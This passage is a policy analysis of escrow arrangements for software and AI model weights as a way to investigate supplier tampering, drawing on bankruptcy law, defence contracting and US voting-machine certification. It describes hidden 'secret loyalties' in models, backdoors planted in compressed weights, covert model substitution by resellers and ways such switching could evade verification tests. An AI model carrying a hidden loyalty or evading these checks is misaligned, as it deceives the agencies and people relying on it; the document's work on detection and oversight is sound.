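An American customer with a perfect deposit could still lose it if the supplier went bankrupt. In bankruptcy, a court-supervised trustee takes charge of the company's property and contracts, and can reject contracts that burden the company. In the 1985 case *Lubrizol*, a federal appeals court let a bankrupt company, Richmond Metal Finishers, reject a technology licence it had granted. Raymond explains that this left the customer unable to use the technology, with only a claim for money against a company that had little. The court acknowledged that such decisions could have "a general chilling effect" on dealings with businesses in financial trouble.

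Congress responded in 1988 with section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code. A customer whose licence the trustee rejects can treat the contract as terminated or keep its rights to the intellectual property, including any under an "agreement supplementary to such contract". According to the Senate's report on the bill, this phrase was meant to cover escrow agreements, and source code was among the things a customer could obtain. In the 2019 trademark case *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology*, the Supreme Court rejected *Lubrizol*'s reasoning, so licences now have some protection outside section 365(n).

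According to Skadden (2010), a customer that uses this protection to keep its rights must continue paying all royalties due under the contract and can't deduct what the supplier owes it. It gets the intellectual property only as it stood on the day of the bankruptcy filing. It also can't force the supplier to carry out the rest of the contract, so it should not expect further repairs or new versions. Regular deposits are therefore important, because the customer may be maintaining the last deposited version for years.

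The supplier's bankruptcy filing is the obvious condition for release, but also the riskiest, because section 365(e) generally invalidates contract terms triggered by a filing. Raymond found no clear authority on whether section 365(n) overrides that rule for escrow. He recommends tying release to another event, such as the trustee's rejection of the licence or a material breach. Ending the contract after a filing can also be risky. In a 1987 case about computer equipment, a buyer called Codex did so without the bankruptcy court's permission and had to pay punitive damages.

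When bankruptcy is not the trigger, the parties have wide freedom to set release conditions, which is useful for a customer worried about tampering. Raymond mentions conditions as loose as the customer's own judgement that there is a reasonable threat to its continued use of the software. A condition based on suspected tampering would be no more unusual than that.

### When the government takes the code directly

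Governments can sometimes avoid escrow by requiring delivery of the code in the contract. The US Defense Department's purchasing rules have long had two such clauses. Under the deferred delivery clause, the contract lists software to be handed over later, and the department can demand it during the contract or for two years afterwards. The deferred ordering clause covers unlisted software. The department can order anything the contractor generated while performing the contract, for up to three years after the work ends, and pays only for converting, copying and delivering it.

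Neither clause requires the department to show that the contractor has failed or done anything wrong, which is a big advantage over escrow when the department suspects tampering. But the ordering clause covers only software generated under the contract, so it would not normally cover most AI models, which are commercial products that companies developed with their own money. It might cover a version that the company fine-tuned for the department. The contractor also holds the only copy until the department asks for it, and could remove signs of tampering before handing it over.

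The British Home Office gets its copies of source code earlier. Its *Model Services Contract* (2026), signed with PA Consulting on 6 January, covers a programme called the Accelerated Capability Environment. The UK Government's accompanying *Schedule 27 (Intellectual Property Rights)* (2025) requires the supplier to deliver the source code of software written specially for the government within five working days of each release, along with the build instructions, test scripts and test data. If the Home Office keeps these deliveries, it will have a dated archive of every version without needing an escrow agent or a release condition. This requirement, too, covers only specially written software, not the supplier's existing products.

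### How often escrow has helped

The best-known sceptic, the lawyer Jonathan Mezrich, argued in *Source Code Escrow: An Exercise in Futility?* (2001) that escrow may be unnecessary because releases are infrequent, software has a limited life and customers were moving to open-source programs, whose code anyone can read. He also criticised escrow agents' terms on confidentiality, liability and indemnity, which matter if an agent loses or leaks the code. In *Source Code Escrow* (2008), an article for the legal news service Law360, the lawyers Helms and Cheng also stressed how rarely releases occur and asked whether customers used escrow simply because others did.

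Released code may not be much use either. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2014) advises customers to consider, before negotiating, whether they would want to use the code and have the staff to maintain it. If not, or if they could easily switch to another product, they may be better off without escrow.

The sceptics are probably right that few customers ever rescue a product through escrow, but the number is unknown because agents hold the records and customers seldom publicise their disputes. The New South Wales deed forbids the agent to disclose information about the deed unless the deed or the law requires it. A count of releases would overstate the number of rescues, since some customers receive code they cannot build.

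Escrow can be worth buying even if it rarely helps, just as house insurance can be worth buying even though most houses never burn down. Suppose 2% of customers have a release within ten years, half of the deposits work, and half of the customers who receive a working deposit have programmers who can use it. Then one customer in 200 rescues its software. If replacing the software would cost $5 million, escrow is worth an average of $25,000 per customer over the ten years, only slightly more than the $20,000 a customer would pay at $2,000 a year. If a full build test raised the share of working deposits from half to nine-tenths, the value would rise to $45,000. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a customer with important software and capable programmers should buy escrow and pay for the test, and that many others should do neither.

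An escrow agreement can also be useful even if the source code is never released. Raymond, who once worked for an escrow company, notes that customers often see the agreement as leverage over a supplier whose support is disappointing, which is also why suppliers dislike it.

Hosted software has revived the argument over escrow. One in-house lawyer, in a discussion published by the Association of Corporate Counsel, said their companies had "simply said 'no'" to escrow because outsiders would find it nearly impossible to run the full service from its source code. Kesslen and Satlin, in *Source Code Escrow Agreements Are Reaching for the Cloud*, agree that the traditional model is not enough. But they argue that customers of hosted software often face a greater risk of losing access than customers who run programs themselves, and report that more of them are demanding escrow. They base this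 on negotiating such contracts almost daily, which is evidence of demand, but it remains unclear how well the newer agreements work when a supplier fails.

### When the supplier is the suspect

Source-code escrow is designed for cases where the supplier has failed or lost interest. Frost Brown Todd's *What Is a Source Code Escrow and When Do I Need One*, a law firm's introduction, describes protection against a provider that goes out of business or discontinues support. That protection may not cover tampering by a supplier that is profitable and still provides helpful support and timely updates.

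Suppose the benefits agency also runs a program that calculates payments, and its source code is held in escrow under the New South Wales deed. In June, someone at the supplier adds a hidden function that approves claims from a few particular people. In September, an auditor notices odd approvals. The supplier is still in business and supporting the program, so if it has deposited the June version as required, the agency has no clear right to have the code released. The agency could end the main contract for breach and then request the code, but it would first need good evidence of the breach, and it wants the code to get that evidence.

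The agency could test the deposit, but it would have to give a week's notice and work "in the presence and with the oversight of the Supplier". The supplier could also object to a general search for hidden functions, because the deed provides for tests of whether the supplier has deposited the right version.

If the supplier left the function out of the deposit, the agency is in a stronger position. Depositing anything other than the version in use breaches the deed, and that breach is a release condition. The supplier would need substantial evidence to oppose the release. But the agency would have to discover the mismatch by building the program from the deposit and comparing the result with its own copy. If the deposited version is wrong, the deed requires the supplier to deliver the right one within two business days. That remedy is sensible for a clerical mistake but would do little to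 punish or explain a deliberate omission.

To deal with tampering, the parties would have to change several terms:

| Term | Ordinary escrow | Escrow against tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Release condition | The supplier fails, stops support or breaches the contract | Reasonable suspicion of an undisclosed change, with examples such as a mismatched hash |
| Who opens the deposit | The customer | An independent examiner |
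| Warning to the supplier | Notice before a test, and a right to attend | None until the examiner has secured a copy |
| Disputed requests | Often, the agent waits for a ruling | The examination goes ahead, and only disclosure of the code to the customer waits |
| Permitted use | Running and repairing the software | Searching it, comparing versions and giving evidence to investigators and courts |
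| Older versions | Of little use once a newer deposit works | The agent keeps every version for years after the contract ends |
| Source of the deposit | The supplier chooses the files | The agent copies them from the system that builds or runs the product |

Using an independent examiner is the change most likely to make the others acceptable. Suppliers already worry that customers will use the threat of release as a bargaining tool, and a right to the code on mere suspicion would make that much easier. If only an examiner bound to secrecy sees the code, a false accusation inconveniences the supplier without exposing its trade secrets, so the threshold for suspicion can be fairly low. Someone outside the agency should also be able to request an examination, in case the hidden function serves one of the agency's senior officials.

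Some minor terms of the New South Wales deed would also cause trouble. The deed ends when the agent releases the deposit to the agency, so the supplier would owe no further deposits just when the agency most wanted to watch for changes. If the agency cancels the deed to save the annual fee and nobody arranges a replacement, the agent must return the material to the supplier, which could then destroy the evidence. If the agent loses a deposit, the supplier provides the replacement, which the agency could check only if the agent had recorded a hash of the original.

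The last row of the table would be the hardest to negotiate, because it would give an outsider access to the supplier's own systems. Without that access, a dishonest supplier can deposit clean code. The benefits agency could catch this in the payments program's case by comparing the deposit with its own copy, but it has no copy of the hosted assistant.

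## Depositing model weights: what an escrow would have to hold and do

If a neutral holder had kept the weights of version A, an investigator could compare them with the model the benefits agency was using in September. No government contract, law or detailed proposal requiring such a deposit appears to be public. Some companies sell AI escrow, but a customer without the weights cannot deposit them. Storing a large model would be cheap. Showing that the deposit matches the model the supplier is running would be much harder, as would protecting it from thieves and from officials who want a copy without the supplier's limits.

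### What exists today

US defence guidance comes closest to a requirement. *PGI 227.72*, guidance for the Pentagon's contracting staff, describes a "data escrow agreement", under which a third party holds software until an event named in the contract. It suggests escrow where delivery or direct access is impractical or too expensive. The passage covers software other than commercial products and does not mention weights. Under a planning guide, *E-2.1 Conduct Acquisition Planning*, officials need only consider escrow.

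In an August 2025 supplement on intellectual property in AI programmes, the Pentagon says staff who intend to retrain a model or move it to another platform should plan how to secure rights to its weights, training data and documentation. Trope counts nine references to retraining in the supplement's 15 pages and criticises it for not settling who would control it. The department wants to be able to modify the model, but an investigator needs an unaltered copy.

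Agencies would have to bargain for a deposit. According to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), a company selling a commercial AI product need not give the government broader rights than its other customers get, and often wants something in return for doing so. GAO, the congressional watchdog, found in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that agencies often buy AI as a service, and that officials at all five agencies it examined had trouble with data and intellectual property rights. Trope recalls a 2006 GAO finding that the Army and Air Force struggled to plan maintenance for equipment such as the C-17 aircraft because they had not secured the technical data at the start, when they had the most bargaining power. An agency that wants weights in escrow should likewise negotiate the deposit before it signs the contract.

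*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules on advanced AI by the think tank CSIS, found that nearly all of them require developers to protect model weights against unauthorised access. A well-guarded escrow deposit would be compatible with that requirement, but lawmakers have not asked for one.

Codekeeper, a commercial escrow company, charges from $599 a month to copy an AI product's models, prompts and workflows into a vault every day and check monthly for missing files. Its *AI escrow* page lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the platforms it covers, but its FAQ says customers "can't deposit the weights of a model" they use through a provider. They can deposit their prompts, settings and any fine-tuned versions they own. The benefits agency's reseller could therefore usefully deposit its system prompt, but the weights would have to come from the developer.

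Another agent, Escode, lists weights and hardware requirements among the items to deposit. For a product built on someone else's model, Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026) recommends depositing the access keys for that model. A key is useful if the reseller fails, but it gives access only to whatever the model's developer is serving at the time.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include research on past models and the models' possible interests. Preservation would also help investigators, because the old version would still exist. But the commitment does not mention system prompts or filters and gives customers no right of access. It could also lapse if the company failed, which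 is when ordinary escrow is supposed to take effect.

An insider could also tamper with a model file in the company's own archive. Anthropic could remove most of that risk by giving an outside body the hash of each model on the day of release. If an investigator later obtained the archived file, a matching hash would show that nobody had altered it since release. This would cost almost nothing and reveal nothing about the weights, so every supplier could do it now.

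### What the deposit would contain

Weights alone would not let an examiner recreate the product that the agency approved. A usable deposit would include at least the following:

| Item | Why an examiner needs it |
|---|---|
| Weights, in every numerical precision the supplier uses | Compressed copies can behave differently from the original |
| Tokenizer, the program that turns text into the numbered tokens a model processes | With the wrong tokenizer, the model produces nonsense |
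| Inference software, which loads the weights and runs the calculations | Someone could hide a rule here that alters only certain requests |
| Configuration, such as temperature, reasoning limits and chip type | Different settings change the answers for innocent reasons |
| System prompts, exactly as they reach the model | Other code may add instructions, as in Grok's July 2025 fault |
| Filters and the rules for sending requests to other models | A different model may answer some requests |
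| Test records from the approval | The examiner can repeat the test and check that the answers agree |
| Dated hashes of everything above | They expose any later substitution |

The first row matters because suppliers often save money by running a compressed copy of the model, which stores each weight less precisely. Sharif's draft specification for signing AI models cites research in which attackers inserted malicious weights into compressed models with an 88.7% success rate, and the models still passed standard security checks. If the supplier deposited only the full-precision weights, an examiner might find nothing wrong with them even though the copy in service had a hidden behaviour.

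Someone should load the deposit when it arrives and repeat the approval test, since an incomplete deposit may be impossible to repair years later. Escode charges from £1,500 to more than £15,000 to verify a software deposit. Verifying a very large model would probably cost more because the tester would have to hire enough chips to run it.

### Storing a model and running it

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month, storing it with a cloud company would cost $40 a month. Keeping 32 versions in three places would take 192 terabytes and cost about $46,000 a year.

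Running the model costs far more than storing it because the weights have to sit in fast memory attached to AI chips, which read them repeatedly as they produce tokens. On chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, the weights alone would fill 11 chips, and an operator would probably use 16 to leave room for users' requests. At an assumed $4 per chip per hour, 16 chips would cost about $560,000 a year, more than 1,000 times the $480 for storing one copy. That excludes the cost of engineers, and a single running copy might be too slow for a busy agency.

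Anthropic also treats preserving weights differently from keeping models in service. The company calls preserving weights a "low-cost first step" but still retires models, because the cost of serving them rises roughly in proportion to their number. After retiring Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept the model available to paying users but did not promise to do the same for other models, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Government buyers may not expect the cost of serving models. Officials on Project Linchpin, the Army's AI infrastructure programme, told GAO that buyers often consider the cost of training a model but overlook the infrastructure for using it.

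An investigation would be much cheaper than a continuing service. Running versions A and B side by side for a week would take an examiner 32 chips for 168 hours and cost about $21,500. The examiner's salary might well exceed that over a long investigation.

### Three uses that need different terms

An agency might want a deposit to keep its service going, to check what the supplier is running, or to investigate a suspected loyalty. An agreement written for continuity would serve the other two purposes badly.

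| Use | What the holder keeps | When access begins | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | The latest working version | When the supplier fails or ends the service | The agency, or a company that runs the model for it |
| Reference copy | Every version that goes into service | From the first day, at regular intervals | An independent tester |
| Evidence | Every version, with its prompts, filters and records, for years | On reasonable suspicion | An independent examiner |

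Codekeeper promises to release the deposit "as last synced and checked", which is what a customer of a failed supplier wants. In the benefits agency's case, though, the latest deposit in September would be version B, and an examiner would have nothing to compare it with. Escrow London's *Single Beneficiary SaaS Escrow Agreement Template* requires a new deposit after each release. Those deposits would form a useful series if the agent kept the older copies, but a supplier might not regard a rewritten system prompt as a release.

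A full series would also help examiners find out when a loyalty first appeared. Suppose the holder has 32 versions, and examiners have found a prompt that reveals the loyalty in the last one. They try the prompt on version 16. If the loyalty is there, they try version 8 next, and if not, version 24. Provided the loyalty persisted once it appeared, five tests are enough to identify the first version that had it. The supplier's access records might then show who worked on that version. The holder could narrow the dates further by keeping checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that checkpoints let evaluators follow how a model's behaviour develops. Examiners could also use model diffing, which here means comparing the internals of the versions on either side of the change.

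The deposit can serve as a reference copy or as evidence only if someone can open it while the supplier is still operating normally, which ordinary escrow terms seldom allow. Inspecting it on a routine schedule, such as monthly, would also avoid alerting anyone that the agency had become suspicious.

### Matching the deposit to the running model

The agency cannot itself hash the weights of a hosted model, but a deposit makes another test possible. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a method in which an auditor who has the weights sends ordinary prompts to the hosted service and collects the answers. The auditor then runs each answer through a local copy of the model, one token at a time, and records the probability the copy gave each token. If another model wrote the answers, too many of the tokens will have low probabilities. The auditor does not need log probabilities from the supplier or control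 over the temperature, so the test would still work if a supplier removed the temperature setting, as Anthropic has done.

In principle, an investigator could use the same calculation on old answers. Suppose the agency has kept a letter that the assistant drafted in July, along with the model's full input, and the holder has versions A and B. If version B assigns each of the letter's 200 tokens a probability that is on average 5% higher than under version A, the letter is 1.05^200, or about 17,000, times more probable under version B. By repeating this for letters from different weeks, an investigator could date the switch from A to B using the agency's files.

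Many current models make this harder because they write hidden reasoning before they answer. The reasoning affects the probabilities, and suppliers often show users only a summary of it. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes a way for a trusted auditor with secret test material to check a model's identity from those summaries. For an investigation, it would be simpler to require the supplier to keep the full reasoning and show it to the examiner.

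Different chips and software can cause false alarms here too, so the test in *API-TAIL* checks whether any acceptable setup could have produced the answers. A dishonest supplier can escape detection more easily if the list of acceptable setups is long, so depositing the exact configuration makes the test stronger.

Sometimes the reseller may have caused the mismatch. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that identifies models by which obscure facts they reliably recall. It found that 7 of 28 resale services gave answers inconsistent with the model they claimed to offer, mostly when the claimed model was one of Anthropic's expensive Claude models. The most likely motive is saving money, and these services may be less careful than a government reseller. But an agency could spend weeks suspecting a developer of tampering when its reseller had substituted a cheaper product.

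These would almost certainly miss a supplier that switched models only when a particular company came up, as would the tests that compare answers over time. *API-TAIL* treats occasional switching as the hard case even when the supplier switches at random and for profit.

Special hardware could help verify the model used for every request. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that computes a hash of the software and weights loaded into it and signs the result with a key the operator cannot access. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* concludes that this is the most robust defence against model substitution in software, but that customers also need a reliable source of the correct hashes. An escrow holder would be well placed to provide them. Sharif's draft specification also has the system sign each answer, so a supplier that sent a few requests to another model could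 not validly sign those answers.

Confirming that the weights in use are the ones an auditor tested is still partly a research project. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists it as an open problem. Customers would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### Theft and trade secrets

Every extra copy of the weights gives thieves another target, and an escrow company is likely to be easier to break into than a leading AI developer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping weights in a small number of places and warns that protecting them against the most capable states could take many years. Developers could reasonably refuse to deposit their most valuable asset with an ordinary commercial escrow company.

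Encrypting the deposited weights and dividing the key among several parties would make the deposit much less useful to a thief. The key is a very large number. In a simple scheme for three parties, a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph at that number, and each party receives a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and so reveal the key, but one point does not, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use a more secure version of this arithmetic and can require, for instance, three shares out of five. The supplier, the agency, the escrow company, a court and an independent auditor might each hold a share.

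The closest published idea is "model locking", which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes as a way to control the release of dangerous models. AI chips would encrypt the weights during training, and nobody could use the model elsewhere without a key from an oversight body. For an escrow, the supplier could encrypt the finished model with ordinary software, without special chips.

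The holder of an encrypted file cannot tell whether it contains version A or random numbers. The supplier should therefore load and hash the weights in front of an independent tester, repeat the approval test, and encrypt the file before the tester leaves. The key-holders expose the weights again whenever they unlock them for an examination.

The alternative is to leave the weights with the supplier and send the examiner there. *PGI 227.72* describes access agreements that let government staff view, download or modify software at a contractor's facility. An outside body would hold only the hashes. The supplier could still destroy an old version, but it could not replace it undetected, and a missing file would be a breach of contract and a good reason to investigate. The examiner would need to bring trusted hashing software and check the computers, since a dishonest supplier would control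 the building and most of what was in it. This is probably the best arrangement for a benefits agency. For a military system, where the supplier's leaders might be suspects, an encrypted copy held elsewhere would be worth the extra risk.

Inspection on the supplier's premises also addresses much of the concern about trade secrets, as long as the examiner takes away findings but no files. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to audit a model without showing the weights to anyone. The supplier publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. An auditor specifies a calculation, and the supplier returns the result with a mathematical proof that it ran that calculation on the committed weights. The auditor does learn the model's architecture. The method suits precise questions, such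 as whether the committed model gives certain answers to 400 test prompts. It would be much less useful for an open-ended search, in which examiners choose each step after seeing the last result, and producing proofs for a trillion-weight model would take an enormous amount of computing.

### A compromised holder, and a government without the supplier's limits

An employee of the escrow company could leak the weights, destroy them, or replace them with a cleaner version. If the agency and the supplier both have the hashes, they can detect a replacement. A second holder of the weights protects against destruction. Dividing the key among five key-holders, so that any three can unlock the weights, protects against leaks. If each has an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.12%. If each also has an independent 5% chance of being missing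 or refusing to cooperate when an investigator needs them, the chance that too few remain to unlock the weights is the same. These figures are too optimistic if one government can put pressure on all five.

Cost is a weaker objection. Storage is cheap, and a supplier's customers could share one deposit. Escode already offers agreements of this kind, so GSA could arrange a shared deposit for each model it makes available to agencies. Most of the money would go on security and skilled examiners.

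The most serious objection is that a deposit could give a government a powerful model without its supplier's limits. Trope reports that in February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make the company provide its services without restrictions. A government that forces a company to retrain a model needs the company's engineers to cooperate. If the weights were in escrow, officials could instead pressure a small storage company and have their own staff retrain the model to remove its refusals or add a secret loyalty to a minister or general.

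*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that a government "cannot verify what it cannot inspect" and needs weights that it can modify and deploy "with no vendor in the loop". The point about inspection is right, but an examiner can inspect a model without any right to retrain it or put it into service. Those rights would also let officials change a model without outsiders knowing. A government that wants a model to modify can use an open-weight one, so the harm a deposit could add depends on how much more capable the deposited model is than open-weight ones.

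A licence that permits only inspection would not physically restrain a government that already had the file. Dividing the key so that government offices could not open the deposit even by working together would be a stronger restraint, especially if someone outside the country held one of the necessary shares. A legislature could still override the arrangement, but it would probably have to do so in public.

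The simplest protection is to leave continuity out of the agreement, so that no event entitles the government to take the weights away. The benefits agency would lose little, because it could not easily afford to run a trillion-weight model. If its supplier failed, it would be better off with a second supplier whose model it had already tested.

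## Voting machines: certified versions, unapproved patches and deposited code

US election officials have used all three measures together for about twenty years. They certify one version of a voting system, require approval before the supplier changes it, and keep a copy of the code. They worry that an insider or intruder could make the machines favour a candidate, which is similar to a secret loyalty in an AI system. The rules have helped to punish a supplier that changed its software without permission. However, there appears to be no public case of a hash check or code deposit exposing deliberate vote-rigging in a certified US system, and some certified systems have kept known flaws for years. Paper ballots have been a more dependable safeguard, but most uses of AI have no equivalent.

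### Uncertified software in 17 California counties

California required suppliers to get state approval for voting software before counties used it. In autumn 2003, Secretary of State Kevin Shelley's office heard that Diebold Election Systems, a large supplier, might have installed uncertified software in Alameda County. The state then audited the other counties that used Diebold's equipment and found uncertified software in all 17. In 14 of them, the software had passed federal tests but lacked state approval. In the other three, including Los Angeles, it had neither passed federal tests nor received state approval.

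In their 20 April 2004 report on the affair, state staff also found that Diebold had put the March primary at risk by seeking last-minute certification of products that had not finished federal testing, according to VotersUnite's *Voting Machine Mess-up Du Jour* (2004). Some counties using electronic machines that month miscounted ballots, opened polling places late and gave voters the wrong ballot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Is Urged to Ban Vote Machine*. A state panel recommended banning one Diebold touch-screen model, of which California had 15,000, and asked the attorney general to investigate the company.

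On 30 April Shelley banned Diebold's touch screens in four counties, as the Santa Clara County Grand Jury later recounted. He also withdrew approval from every other electronic voting system in the state, including its competitors' systems, according to the Austin Chronicle's *Naked City*. Counties could regain approval if they met new security conditions. "They broke the law," Shelley said of Diebold in the Los Angeles Times' *State Blocks Digital Voting*. The company had apologised for using unapproved software in Alameda County but disputed the wider accusations. Later that year it agreed to pay $2.6 million to settle a civil suit by the state and the county.

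Avi Rubin, a computer scientist who had co-written an early study of security flaws in voting machine software, told Democracy Now! that California had acted because of unauthorised patches, not security problems as such. Nobody showed that the new software had changed any votes, but because the rule was about versions, Shelley did not have to prove that the software was harmful or that anyone meant harm. An agency with a pinned AI model would have the same advantage. But Diebold had broken California's rule in 17 counties before the state checked what the machines were running.

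### North Carolina's escrow law

A UniLect voting system lost more than 4,500 ballots in North Carolina in the 2004 election, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2005), a digital rights group. In August 2005 the state passed a strict law requiring suppliers to put into escrow all source code "relevant to functionality, setup, configuration, and operation of the voting system" (quoted in NCVoter's *Legal Actions*). Suppliers also had to identify their programmers, which would help an investigator looking for an insider.

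The state Board of Elections and the chairs of the state's political parties could inspect the code while the supplier was still in business, unlike most commercial escrow customers. Including the parties was sensible, because each has a reason to look for code that helps the other. An AI escrow could likewise choose examiners who would not all benefit from the same hidden loyalty in the model.

Diebold sued the board on 4 November 2005, asking for an exemption. David Bear, a company spokesman, told Computerwoche that suppliers could not provide the source code of third-party programs in their systems, and that the state had found no supplier able to comply. His point was reasonable, since Diebold's touch screens ran on Microsoft Windows, whose code Diebold did not own. A reseller of a hosted AI model would have the same problem with the model's weights.

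The court dismissed the suit, as EFF announced in *E-Voting Company Forced to Comply with Election Transparency Laws*. *North Carolina Certifies Voting Machine Vendors* (Carlson, 2005) reported that on 1 December the board nevertheless certified Diebold and its competitor ES&S, and conditionally certified a third company, Sequoia. EFF then sued the board on behalf of Joyce McCloy, a local activist. It argued that the board had to review all the code before certifying a system and could not have done so, because the suppliers had not provided the third-party programs. The board replied that those programs were exempt, and the court denied EFF's motion.

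Diebold still had to deposit its code by 22 December. According to EFF, it could not meet the deadline and withdrew from the state, offering to help "revise" the law so that all suppliers could comply. ES&S took over the business. It is unclear whether ES&S deposited every third-party component or the board accepted less.

No examination of a North Carolina deposit appears to have become public, though the board or a party may have examined one privately. If nobody has, the deposits could still serve as evidence after an incident, but they would not have stopped a hidden function from going into use.

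### How federal certification works

The Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a federal agency, certifies voting systems under procedures in the Election Assistance Commission's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual Version 3.0*. Suppliers take part voluntarily, although some states require federal certification. The main steps are:

1. The supplier registers, hands over its written policies for controlling changes and agrees to report malfunctions to the EAC within 15 business days.
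2. An accredited laboratory writes a test plan for the EAC to approve. It then reviews the source code, tests the system against federal guidelines and tries to break into it.
3. The laboratory makes a "trusted build". It wipes a computer, installs the necessary tools, checks the hashes of the reviewed source code and compiles the program itself. The supplier may watch. The laboratory records hashes of the resulting files and installs them on the system under test.
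4. The laboratory deposits the source code, the finished program, the build instructions and the build computer's storage drive with the EAC.
5. The supplier provides a tool with which election officials can check that a machine's files match the certified ones.
6. The EAC certifies that exact configuration. Any modification it has not authorised voids the certificate.

The Election Assistance Commission (EAC) also updated its rules for the laboratories in its *Voting System Test Laboratory Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 9 March.

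The trusted build avoids a major weakness of ordinary escrow, in which the supplier chooses what to deposit. The laboratory compiles the code it has reviewed, so as long as counties install that build, the supplier cannot show the laboratory clean code and deliver something else. For AI, the closest equivalent would be for a laboratory to hash the weights it had tested and install that same file on the agency's servers. Neither procedure would find a hidden function that the reviewers missed. The laboratory checks voting code against federal guidelines, which is easier than working out whether any part of it has a secret purpose.

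The field checks depend partly on the supplier because it makes the checking tool. The laboratory must test the tool, but the EAC only "may" review it. An independent source of the correct hashes helps. In November 2025 the EAC approved revised instructions from the supplier Hart that make it easier to compare a manual hash check with values from the EAC's repository (Election Assistance Commission, *HRT-01720*, 2025).

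The EAC visits factories at least every two years, with at least 24 hours' notice. It can inspect machines in use only if a state or local election authority invites it or gives permission, so local officials do most of the routine checking. These officials vary widely in how much time and technical skill they have.

A matching hash also does not verify everything that affects the count. For each election, officials load new data listing the contests, candidates and ballot positions, which is a bit like giving an AI model a system prompt. An error in this data can send votes to the wrong candidate even though every certified program file is unchanged.

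### Minor changes and the dispute over them

A supplier that wants to alter a certified system has three routes:

| Route | What qualifies | Review before use |
|---|---|---|
| Minor change | A small change that leaves the counting logic, accuracy and overall function alone, and needs less than about 100 hours of laboratory work | The laboratory endorses it and the EAC approves it in writing |
| Modification | Any larger change to existing hardware or software | The laboratory tests the change, the parts it affects and the whole system, and the EAC issues a new certificate |
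| Emergency waiver | A change without which officials cannot use the system in an imminent election | As much testing as time allows, with the rest after the election |

Under the EAC's manual, a laboratory and then the EAC itself judge how much a change matters, whereas GSA's clause for AI leaves that judgment to the supplier. A change cannot count as minor if it has a "reasonable and identifiable potential" to affect the system's performance and compliance. The laboratory must also provide hashes of the altered software.

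The Election Assistance Commission (EAC) used to call minor changes "de minimis". Its *NOC 19-01* extended the category to software in November 2019. In 2025, critics claimed that Pro V&V, one of the laboratories, had used the category to approve sweeping changes to machines in more than 40% of US counties before the 2024 election, without public notice, formal testing or outside oversight.

The complaint about oversight looks weak, because the rules require approval from the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) as well as the laboratory. The EAC also publishes a searchable list, *Engineering Change Orders* (2025), showing the supplier, laboratory, affected system and approval date for each change. The critics' complaint about testing is stronger, because a minor change gets much less testing than a modification. Outsiders see only a short description of the change, so they cannot easily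 judge whether the laboratory chose the right category. That is a reason for closer scrutiny, but not evidence that anyone altered votes.

Approval can be quick. On 20 August 2026 Clear Ballot submitted a change that let its scanner software use a sensor already in the machines, so that the feature would be ready for the November election. The EAC approved it the next day, according to *CBG-CV25-9* (2026). The laboratory may have started its work earlier, and the change was probably harmless. But someone who wanted to add a hidden function would have good reason to put it in a small, useful update with a deadline.

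Minor changes also do not require a new version name or certification number. Two machines with the same certificate can therefore run slightly different software, much as OpenAI has updated models without renaming them. Someone who checks the EAC's records and hashes can tell the versions apart, but the certificate alone does not show the difference.

### What checks in the field have caught

Suspicious officials, outside groups and volunteers uncovered the best-documented discrepancies. For example, ES&S presented a machine with a modem as federally certified when the certificate did not cover the modem. The EAC rebuked the company after two campaign groups discovered the claim and complained, according to The Fulcrum's *Federal slap on the wrist for a voting equipment maker's misleading claims*. A hash check of the certified software would not necessarily have detected the modem.

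There are no public cases in which a hash check caught deliberate tampering, but the reason is unclear. There may have been no tampering to catch, the checks may have discouraged it, or many machines may go unchecked for long periods. Even frequent checks would not reveal a fault in the certified version itself.

After the November 2008 election, volunteers in Humboldt County, California, scanned the paper ballots and counted 216 more votes than the official total, mostly because Diebold's GEMS software had dropped a batch of 197 mail-in ballots. Route Fifty's *Flaw in vote-tallying software silently deletes votes* (2009) quotes California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, who wrote that Diebold had known about the error since October 2004 at the latest. The company had not told her office or the EAC. A hash check would not have caught the error. The volunteers found the missing votes because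 they had the ballots and did not need the company's help.

### How approval delays security fixes

Full recertification is slow. Hart applied for certification of Verity Vanguard 1.1 on 7 August 2025, and the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) certified it on 26 June 2026, more than ten months later. The EAC adopted new guidelines in 2021, and more than four years later the Congressional Research Service counted only one system certified to them. Some security patches can qualify as minor changes, which speeds up approval but reduces scrutiny.

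Georgia has not updated its voting software statewide since buying the system from Dominion in 2019, even though fixes exist. Researchers reported in 2022 that someone could use public voting data to work out how some people had voted, but state officials mostly dismissed the problem as too complicated to exploit. In 2026, Princeton researcher Max Springer used AI to search public databases and identified, with fair confidence, how more than 2,200 people had voted in two counties' May primaries (Groves, 2026, *Georgia passed on election upgrades. A Princeton researcher exploited weakness in system*).

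Dominion had released several updates in the meantime, but money and timing were the main obstacles to installing them. Officials estimated that installing a simple patch on tens of thousands of machines would cost $15 million, and the legislature did not fund it. By August 2026, officials said it was too late to update before the November election. Keeping the same version since 2019 had prevented updates from introducing new faults, but the old flaw became easier to exploit as AI improved.

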